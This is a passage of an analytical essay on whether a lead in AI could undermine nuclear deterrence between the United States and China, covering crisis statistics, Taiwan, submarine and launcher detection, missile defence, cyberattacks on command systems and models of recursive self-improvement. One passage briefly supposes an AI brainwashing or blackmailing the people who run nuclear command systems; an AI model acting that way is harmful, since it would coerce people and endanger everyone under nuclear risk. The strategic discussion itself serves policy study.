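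Critics question whether leaders think this way. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, nuclear strategy scholar Charles Glaser objects that Kroenig has not answered the long-standing case against superiority under mutual assured destruction. A reviewer for NDU Press (2018) asks whether any political stake would be worth 50 million casualties but not 70 million. Such a stake is hard to think of, but the objection is weaker when one arsenal is small and vulnerable. A leader might run some risk of losing one city for a stake that would not justify losing fifty.

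Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute the assumption that second-strike forces stay secure. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. Guidance and sensors keep improving, so a missile that was safe in its silo or on its truck in one decade may be an easy target in the next.

Brendan Green and Austin Long point out that during the Cold War, the United States put great effort into tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, which were supposed to be impossible to find. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises this school's common finding that nuclear states have constantly tried to cancel their rivals' advantages and make their rivals' forces easier to destroy. If leaders had believed that mutual vulnerability was permanent, they would have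 had little reason to pay for this. Part of Green's explanation is that neither government could be sure the stalemate would survive new inventions.

The United States also sought nuclear superiority because it was protecting allies as well as itself. The Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in Europe, so American strategy relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. Such a threat is hard to believe from a country that would be destroyed in return, so Washington wanted forces that could limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. Leaving Western Europe to defend itself would have made vulnerability easier to accept, but West Germany might then have built a bomb. Advocates of restraint have less use for superiority. Their proposal suits a country with few allies to defend better than it suits the United States with its current alliances.

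Mutual vulnerability did not end competition between the superpowers, which spent decades looking for ways to disarm each other. This counts against the fifth premise, that parity can last. It is weaker evidence against deterrence itself, because neither side became confident enough to try.

### Statistical studies of nuclear crises

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested his theory that nuclear superiority helps a state win crises. He studied 20 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. These involved 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. The side with the larger arsenal was still more likely to win in a regression that controlled for conventional strength, second-strike capability and what was at stake.

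Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, reached almost the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. They studied 210 compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change its behaviour and threatens force if it refuses. A threat succeeded if the target complied before the challenger used force. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, gives the main results. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time (ten cases), compared with 32 percent for other states. Having nuclear weapons when the target had none gave no statistically detectable advantage. Among nuclear-armed opponents, a larger arsenal did not help either. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats lack credibility because the challenger seldom has enough at stake, can usually rely on conventional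 forces and would face an international backlash.

The two studies measure different things. A country can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, and most crises do not involve a compellent threat. Both results could therefore be true if nuclear superiority helps countries defend the status quo but not change it.

Kroenig's result, however, is fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-analysed his data in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). The two sides of a crisis are not independent observations, since one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but a coding error sorted his 52 observations into 17 groups instead of 26. His original p-value was 0.003, meaning that an association at least this strong would appear about three times in a thousand if superiority made no difference. Fixing the error raised the p-value to 0.04, and a better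 correction for small samples raised it to 0.07, above Kroenig's threshold of 0.05.

Higgins and colleagues also disputed how Kroenig had classified several cases. France had no usable arsenal in the Berlin crisis of 1961, and nobody could say with confidence whether India or Pakistan had the larger nuclear arsenal around 2000. If the proposed corrections have even a 5 percent chance of being right, the effect of superiority is no longer statistically significant, including at a looser threshold of 0.10. The side with more nuclear weapons was also the stronger conventional power in nearly every case, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two advantages with these data.

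A secure second strike held up best in the re-analysis and was associated with winning in almost every version of the model. This result fits Schelling's and Waltz's views better than Kroenig's, although the three critics warn against firm conclusions from so few cases. Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* reports that a later study by Logan used better measures of the nuclear balance. Simple stockpile counts can mislead. In one year, the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads, but only about half were loaded on missiles or aircraft. Logan also found that superiority was not a significant factor in crisis outcomes.

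A deeper problem is that most of these cases contain no nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that were backed by an explicit or tacit nuclear threat. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, one of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis, where both sides got some of what they wanted. They reject the claim that a larger arsenal matters when both sides have large forces that would survive an attack. But they expect a big advantage to help when the threat surprises the target, because a government that first learns of its rival's weapons during a crisis has had no chance to avoid a confrontation it would lose. A secret leap in AI could produce a similar surprise (see "How suddenly one side could pull ahead").

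Statistics are unlikely to end this dispute. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that such crises follow several different logics, so the results change with the cases and methods researchers choose. A commentary from the Stimson Center says the argument depends on a few truly dangerous crises, not marginal ones such as those over the Congo and Angola. For the AI debate, the studies offer little reason to think a modest lead in nuclear weapons ever gave a country much influence over a rival with a secure second strike. They contain no case in which one side could reliably disarm such a rival, so they cannot show how valuable a decisive lead would be.

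### The stability-instability paradox and Taiwan

Mutual vulnerability may prevent nuclear war and still make smaller wars more likely. If two rivals are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, each may feel safer starting a limited conventional fight. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. The usual example is the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. But a stable nuclear balance could instead calm the whole relationship, if both sides conclude that they cannot change much by force.

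Taiwan is where the paradox would matter most between the United States and China. Beijing claims the island and might try to take it by blockade or invasion. If Chinese leaders believe that American presidents would never risk a nuclear strike on Los Angeles to defend Taipei, they may expect a conventional war, which they would fight close to home. According to Pacific Forum's *Should the United States acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China?*, American officials worry that admitting to mutual vulnerability could make Beijing more aggressive towards its neighbours and America's allies.

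The paradox also gives the United States more freedom. If China is equally unwilling to start a nuclear war, American forces can defend Taiwan without expecting one. The outcome would then depend on the conventional balance, where better AI could help directly by finding ships, guiding drones or disrupting an enemy's networks. This is a serious problem for advocates of parity, because rough parity in AI could leave Taiwan less safe than an American lead would, even if it made the American homeland no less safe. Someone who thinks the United States should not fight for Taiwan can accept that cost, but should acknowledge it openly.

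Neither government can be sure that a war over Taiwan would stay limited. Schelling built a theory of coercion on this uncertainty, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to start an all-out nuclear war may not be believable, but a threat to begin something that could get out of control is easier to believe. In his Berlin memo, he suggested that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use a few to frighten Soviet leaders rather than to win the battle. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, called this "a mug's game". If America used three weapons, he warned, the Soviets might use six, and sooner or later somebody would decide to launch a full first strike. The fear of such escalation probably gives Taiwan some protection, but only because there is a real chance of disaster.

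The one Taiwan crisis in Kroenig's data is weak evidence. In 1995 China began holding threatening military exercises near the island, and the United States sent naval forces. Kroenig counts this as an American victory. Higgins and colleagues call it a stalemate, because nobody knows whether China intended to invade and because China did deter Taiwan from declaring independence. The conventional balance near the island also favoured the United States much more than it does now. *Threading the Needle* (2025) finds that nuclear superiority helps mainly when a state under pressure has weak conventional forces and a much larger nuclear arsenal than its challenger, and that such a state often makes nuclear threats as a last resort. The United States could fit that description if China gained a conventional advantage around Taiwan.

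### Washington's refusal to accept vulnerability to China

The United States has never officially accepted mutual vulnerability with China, though it was franker with the Soviet Union. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that admitting how much damage a war would do helped Washington during the Cold War, because it proved that America understood the risks of defending its allies and accepted them anyway. The essay says China can also inflict immense damage on the United States, but that Americans have been slower to admit this, partly because China's arsenal is so much smaller.

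American policy also aims to limit the damage if deterrence fails. Talmadge (2019), a specialist in nuclear strategy, explains that Washington would do this mainly with missile defences and counterforce weapons, which destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. She stresses that this does not mean the United States plans to start a nuclear war. But Chinese planners have to consider that the same weapons could also support an American first strike. In testimony to Congress's commission on China, Talmadge (2021) judged that many of China's recent changes to its arsenal were clearly meant to help it survive such a strike and did not by themselves imply that it had abandoned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

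In unofficial talks, Chinese strategists have repeatedly asked the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability. According to Pacific Forum, China has far fewer weapons and says it is not trying to match the American total, so it wants reassurance that Washington does not seek "absolute security", the ability to cancel China's deterrent. The two governments have never held formal, in-depth talks on nuclear weapons, and Beijing is partly responsible. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that American attempts to start a dialogue made little progress because Chinese officials insisted on stabilising the political relationship first.

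A 2010 reply to Lieber and Press, published by the Carnegie Endowment, called mutual vulnerability "a fact, not a choice" and urged Washington to admit it in the hope of better talks. *The Indo-Pacific Stability-Instability Paradox* recommends that the United States formally acknowledge vulnerability but refuse to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so that Beijing could not assume that a war over an ally would stay conventional.

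Chinese leaders already know what their missiles can do, so an American acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability would probably embolden them less than opponents fear. It probably wouldn't reassure them as much as supporters hope either, unless Washington also limited the weapons that worry them. American policy has been moving the other way with Golden Dome, an ambitious missile-defence programme that the Modern War Institute warns might lead adversaries to automate part of their retaliation. Advocates of AI parity would therefore have to persuade Washington to tolerate in AI something it has not openly conceded about missiles, even though it has been living with vulnerability to China's nuclear weapons.

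## Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Even superintelligence would not give the United States or China a fully decisive lead if the other could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The first premise of the parity argument, that a decisive lead is unlikely or would not last, therefore depends largely on whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

Some writers think a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligence would use better sensors to find a rival's weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) report in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists could quickly develop "superweapons" and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

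### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country could use AI to end mutual vulnerability only by destroying a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire or by building a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely.

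To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. AI could improve the plan, but thousands of sensors, missiles and people would still have to work as intended. If the attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each launcher.

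The attacker also could not rehearse the strike. Engineers can learn from an air traffic system's daily failures, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. Simulations would rest on guesses about that enemy's forces. AI might well improve them, but Fearon points out that it would be very hard to tell whether the new simulations were better or just misleading. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, asking whether a president who was told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with certainty would believe it, and whether he would then risk American cities by acting on it.

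The defender can also randomise. If a commander chooses a route by flipping a coin in private, no AI can predict the route, because it has no access to the result. Randomising protects plans better than objects, since it does not hide a truck that a satellite can already see.

Finally, a country that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver bombs in other ways. Fearon suggests it could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, noting that drug smugglers get huge volumes past the authorities and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. The country could also station weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move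 to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

Some of these substitutes are better than others. Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, so it is a poor place to hide a missile submarine. Smuggled bombs would take time to put in place, and if one were found in Chicago, it might start the war it was meant to prevent. But the list shows that an attacker would have to block every means of delivery, including some it had not thought of.

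### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm China or Russia, an attacker would first have to find weapons that move. AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that detect surface wakes. Underwater drones could fill the gaps. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, thinks physics would still favour the submarine. Seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Drones have limited endurance, and the attacker would have to place many sensors in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

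Some evidence favors the attacker. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

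AI has a better chance on land. It is already good at recognising a type of vehicle in large numbers of satellite images, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. Hitting a launcher that keeps moving is harder. If a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour across open country and the attacker saw it 30 minutes ago, it could now be anywhere within 30 kilometres of that spot. If one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres, the attacker needs at least 36 warheads to cover that area, but only one if AI cuts the delay to five minutes.

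Roads and terrain would make the real search area smaller. But a missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so a launcher could travel 30 kilometres before impact even if the attacker knew exactly where it was at the moment of firing. Even with perfect surveillance, the attacker would therefore need weapons close by or warheads that could change course in flight. The countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions decoy vehicles and netting over roads. Launchers could also drive faster, and doubling their speed would quadruple the search area.

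Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more sensors will never fully solve this problem. Lin (2025) explains his two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. First, some data will be wrong because of faulty sensors or enemy deception. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing, and cannot get that theory from the same unreliable data. The second reason is computational complexity. Fifty reports, each either true or false, allow more than a quadrillion combinations. Good algorithms can rule out most of them without checking each one, but for some problems the work grows so fast that no computer could finish in time to launch an attack.

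Lin admires the book but sees two gaps in the second argument. Complexity results describe the worst case, and a commander may face an easier one. Approximate answers also often take far less computing than exact ones. Neither gap is much help to an attacker trying to disarm its rival completely, because the defender will use decoys and jamming to make the problem as hard as it can, and an approximate answer that misses three launchers is a failure. But an attacker that only wants to reduce the damage from retaliation could make good use of approximate answers.

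The record of past predictions also supports Geist. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, Ronald Fogelman, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the earth's surface. That period is over, but both armies in Ukraine still use large numbers of decoys to draw fire. AI should make decoys better too. The Modern War Institute describes underwater drones that would imitate a missile submarine's signature, and software that would splice fake images into an enemy's satellite feed. The defender also knows its own forces and can test which tricks hide them, while the attacker has to guess. A lead in AI might outweigh that advantage for a time, if the leader improved its sensors faster than the follower improved its deceptions.

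### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in less than 30 minutes. AI could help track missiles and spot decoys, and it might also design lighter interceptors. But adding decoys usually costs less than adding interceptors, and an attacker can disguise its missile tests to feed the defender's algorithms misleading data. According to Winter-Levy, American officials are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. A project of that size would also be visible for years, giving rivals time to respond.

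Even a shield combined with a first strike might not overcome China's nuclear deterrent. Suppose China has 600 warheads ready to use, about its present total. An American strike destroys 95 percent of them and a shield stops 90 percent of the rest, both of which would be extraordinary achievements. On average, three warheads would still hit the United States, and if each warhead's fate were independent of the others', the chance that none did would be about 5 percent. China can offset a great deal of American AI by building more warheads. War on the Rocks reports that it is on course for around 1,500 by 2035. With that many, an average of 7.5 would get through, and the chance of none would fall to about one in 1,800.

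Even if AI could not fully disarm China, it might make American nuclear threats somewhat more believable by reducing the number of American cities China could destroy in retaliation from, say, 30 to three. Past nuclear crises give little reason to expect a large effect (see "Mutual vulnerability and parity in nuclear strategy").

### Breaking into command systems

An attacker that can stop the order to fire nuclear weapons may not have to destroy them. Intruders could blind early-warning systems, block messages or, most ambitiously, disable the weapons themselves. Winter-Levy considers such interference the most plausible way for AI to affect deterrence, and the hardest to assess.

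Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find thousands of flaws across military networks, including command systems, and work out how to combine them. Defenders have long assumed that they could patch a flaw before an enemy used it, but these models make that assumption less reliable. Even with fairly simple tools, Pentagon testers routinely found mission-critical flaws between 2012 and 2017 in nearly all the weapon systems then under development.

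None of this shows that an AI could enter a nuclear command network. Models have had their best public results on software they could examine and run, such as web browsers, or on simulated networks without active defenders. Nuclear networks are secret and partly cut off from other systems. An intruder would need to stay inside one undetected for a long time, and discovery could set off a crisis. The intruder could test its attack only on a copy, which would be no more accurate than the intruder's knowledge of the original.

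Fearon's main answer to the cyber threat is to isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks. Isolation helps but is not a complete defence: the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control system had no internet connection. Fearon also suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. If the sender and receiver use each table only once and keep it secret, no amount of computing can break the code, though a spy could still copy the table.

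He adds that an attack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But even a six-hour blackout might give the attacker enough time to find and destroy launchers that were waiting for orders.

Countries can prepare to retaliate even if an attack cuts their communications. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. These arrangements make cutting communications much less useful, so deterrence could survive advanced AI, but they also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib warn that governments might accept that danger if they feared AI-enabled domination enough.

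### One flaw that disables many weapons

Fearon's conclusion is most vulnerable to a common-cause failure, the kind of shared flaw that undermined the survival estimates in the previous section. His argument from complexity is persuasive because an attacker has to succeed thousands of times in a row, but an attacker who could exploit a shared flaw would need to succeed only once.

In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers had a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. If every launcher needed the same radio receiver to fire, and the attacker had a method of disabling the receiver that worked 90 percent of the time, its chance of stopping all 100 from firing would rise to 90 percent, even though this method is less reliable than the first. Another 100 launchers with the same receiver would not help the defender, but a second, unrelated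 system would. An attacker with a 90 percent chance against each system would have an 81 percent chance of beating two and a 59 percent chance of beating five. Submarines that could fire without receiving an order would help the defender much more.

Something similar happened by accident in October 2010, when launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of America's land-based force at the time, for most of an hour. The missiles were in separate silos, spread out so that no single bomb could destroy them, but they depended on the same electronics, and a badly seated circuit card caused the failure. An Inkstick podcast on whether anyone could hack a nuclear weapon asks how hard it would be for an enemy to do such a thing on purpose.

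Winter-Levy notes that nuclear powers keep several kinds of weapon and run their command networks on different frequencies and software. But two systems that look separate may contain the same chip, or rely on the same supplier or the same few lines of code. An AI that can read millions of lines of code is well suited to finding these shared dependencies. The defender could use its own AI to find and remove them first, if that AI was nearly as good as the attacker's and the defender was willing to let it examine the most secret systems.

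Attackers can also suffer common-cause failures. If a single AI model identifies every target, a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere, and the attacker would find out too late.

Public evidence doesn't show whether either country's arsenal has a flaw of this kind. A shared flaw would most help an attacker that could trust an untested method, which is still a good reason for caution.

### Calvinball and the limits of foresight

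Fearon compares much of the debate about AI and deterrence to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. When someone supposes that AI could take over nuclear command systems, he replies that governments can isolate them. If the next suggestion is that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems, he admits that he has no answer, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems. He argues that states could respond to perfect missile defence by smuggling in bombs, and writes that if AI could detect every smuggled bomb, that "would really be something."

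He objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it. The only rational response would be to destroy AI research everywhere. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own government with them.

One objection is that superintelligence would, by definition, think of things that people cannot, so a list of attacks and countermeasures drawn up by people may leave out the attack that matters. In 1930, an expert listing ways to destroy a city would not have included nuclear fission, which nobody discovered until 1938. Fearon tries to set limits on what AI could do. He says it cannot travel faster than light or guess a private coin flip, but acknowledges that these limits are loose. His examples of smuggled bombs and hidden submarines are also hypothetical.

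The reply shows that AI might overcome deterrence, but not how likely that is. Fearon's analysis supports his cautious claim that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike, but not the flat statement in his conclusion that AI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution". Goldstein and Salib are more balanced. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume that it will be godlike.

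The hope that AI will bring powers no one can foresee is also a weak reason to seek a lead. A government that cannot describe the weapon it hopes to get cannot know how big a lead it needs, or when its lead is big enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that there may be no single decisive step in capability. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29 (see "How suddenly one side could pull ahead").

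The people deciding whether to use a new weapon would also have to trust it. They might trust an AI that had been right about many surprising things, particularly if they could test part of its plan in secret. But they would still be risking their own cities on a method they might not understand.

### If deterrence holds, parity matters less too

If nuclear deterrence makes a lead in AI less valuable, it also makes falling behind less harmful, as Lonergan and Jensen's case for restraint implies. Fearon observes that North Korea has less than a tenth of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. If North Korea can deter the United States, the United States could deter a China with better AI, as long as China could not disarm it.

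A Chinese lead in AI would also threaten America's nuclear deterrent less than an equal American lead would threaten China's. The United States has thousands of warheads, and its submarines have direct access to two oceans. China would struggle to attack those submarines even if it used AI to work out roughly where they were. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, notes that China would have to use much of its stock of about 600 warheads to strike large areas of ocean.

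A country that trails in AI does not need frontier models to protect its nuclear weapons with netting, decoys and faster trucks. It probably does need them to defend its computer networks against an AI that finds flaws quickly, unless it removes computers from the most important parts of the system. China's lag of several months in AI hacking ability may therefore worry Beijing more than its lag on general benchmarks.

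If nuclear deterrence does not hold against a country with a lead in AI, that lead becomes extremely valuable. Parity in AI would then keep the peace only if AI protected nuclear weapons at least as well as it helped to find them.

Even a robust deterrent would not protect everything Washington cares about. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose "the power to police the globe". It could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so the side with better conventional forces would probably win there. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground.

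## How suddenly one side could pull ahead

Chinese models are now roughly four to eight months behind American ones. The resulting gap in capability depends on how fast AI improves, so the gap can grow even if the lag does not.

### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose the follower is always six months behind the leader. If capability doubles every seven months, the leader is 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the leader is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as capable. The gap is larger in the second case because capability grows more during the same six months.

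Both doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. A model six months behind a leading model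 with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 15 hours at the slower pace and 8.5 hours at the faster one.

A time horizon three times as long does not make a country three times as powerful, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier work. Ratios also depend on the scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A ratio is most useful for comparing two dates on one scale. The leader can coerce a rival only if it can do something dangerous that the rival can neither match nor withstand, and we can't tell from a ratio when it has reached that point.

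### When AI speeds up AI research

Steady doubling keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant. It would stop being constant if AI did more and more of the research that improves AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. A simple model of this feedback has capability A growing at the rate

dA/dt = kA^b

where k is a constant and b describes how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−b) times as long as the one before.

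If b is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks. With b = 1/2, capability eventually grows as the square of time. A leader 12 months into the process would be four times as capable as a follower six months into it. Four years later it would be only 1.2 times as capable, although the absolute difference would have grown. If b equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant.

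If b is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the ratio grows. For b = 2, Ord describes an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and because they run on those computers, every doubling of computing speed also doubles their speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, which adds up to infinitely many doublings within four years. The model's explosion date is the date at which capability would become infinite.

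With b = 2, a leader s months from its explosion date is (s + 6)/s times as capable as a follower six months behind.

| Months until the leader's explosion date | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 |

The two countries look close for most of this time. A government that compared them 12 months before the explosion date would find a ratio of 1.5. The ratio would rise to 2 six months before that date and to 7 one month before it.

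This model is stylised. In reality, nothing would become infinite, because physical limits would slow progress before the explosion date. The model also assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, with the same resources and no copying. It is useful mainly for showing that a small gap can look stable and soon become large.

### Why an explosion might be slower than the equation implies

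Ord's main correction is that AI improves in steps rather than continuously, because researchers have to design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. He calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however much each generation adds. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Software that helps a model use tools may take seconds to redesign, but a better method of pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

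This makes an explosion date less likely, but one side could still pull ahead. Growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time, and the gap would then keep widening. A shorter generation time also widens the gap, because the same lag then covers more generations. Suppose each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last and the follower is six months behind. If a generation takes six months, the follower trails by one generation and the leader is 1.5 times as capable. If a generation takes one month, the follower trails by six generations and the leader is about 11 times as capable.

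Ord sketches a plausible course for AI capability in four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at a speed set by human researchers. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over their work, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off at some ceiling. Suppose capability doubles every six months in the first phase and every month in the third. A country six months ahead would have twice its rival's capability in the first phase, and 64 times its rival's capability after six months in the third. If both countries eventually reached the same ceiling, the gap would close.

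How far the leader could pull ahead therefore depends heavily on the height of the ceiling. Ord lists several things that could stop an explosion early, including a shortage of training data in some fields, the limits of silicon chips, and flaws in the AI that starts it. If the ceiling were only ten times as high as the leader's capability when the acceleration began, the ratio could never get near 64. Even a temporary 64-fold lead might be enough for the leader to disarm its rival or stop it from catching up (see "Whether a first mover could make its lead permanent").

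### What determines the strength of the feedback

Economists who study innovation offer one way to estimate b. In the version Ord explains, A is how efficiently AI uses computing power, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. More researchers speed up progress, but less than proportionally, because they duplicate one another's work. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If research speed is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, and each doubling of A makes further proportional gains 2^β times as hard, then b = 1 + λ − β.

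The feedback accelerates when λ is greater than β. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.3 times as hard, the next doubling comes about 15 percent faster. If each doubling makes the next one twice as hard, progress slows by a quarter, and a small initial gap would tend to shrink. Ord notes that this models efficiency rather than intelligence, and that AI could also work on making its successors smarter, so the model may understate the possible speed.

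Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, have done much of the recent work on these models. Ord discusses one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which AI shortens the training of its successor, which then shortens the next training run. Eth and Davidson expect this to stop once training time reaches a minimum. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, as saying that without a collective slowdown, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". At that rate, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

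Rendall and his co-authors call the philosopher David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" perhaps one of the two strongest replies to such ideas. Thorstad thinks the growth they require is implausible because good ideas become harder to find, and because chips and energy impose physical limits. A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, so if most of AI research were automated, the remaining steps might still limit the pace. He also argues that intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it, since exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance.

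His first two objections are reasons to expect a high β and a low λ, and so a low b, but they do not settle whether b is below 1, which depends on how the opposing effects compare. The last objection is weaker because, as Ord points out about chess, a gain that is steady on one scale may be exponential on another. Still, Ord told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that he thought recursive self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

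### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The shortening of METR's doubling time is one sign that progress has accelerated. Another is that loss has been falling faster in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this loss in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fit the data well, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a developer six months behind would have a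 loss 0.078 higher than the leader's, up from 0.011 at the old rate.

AI may not have caused this. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have fixed a problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had, which would make loss fall steeply for a while and then more slowly again. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, and the loss data alone don't rule it out.

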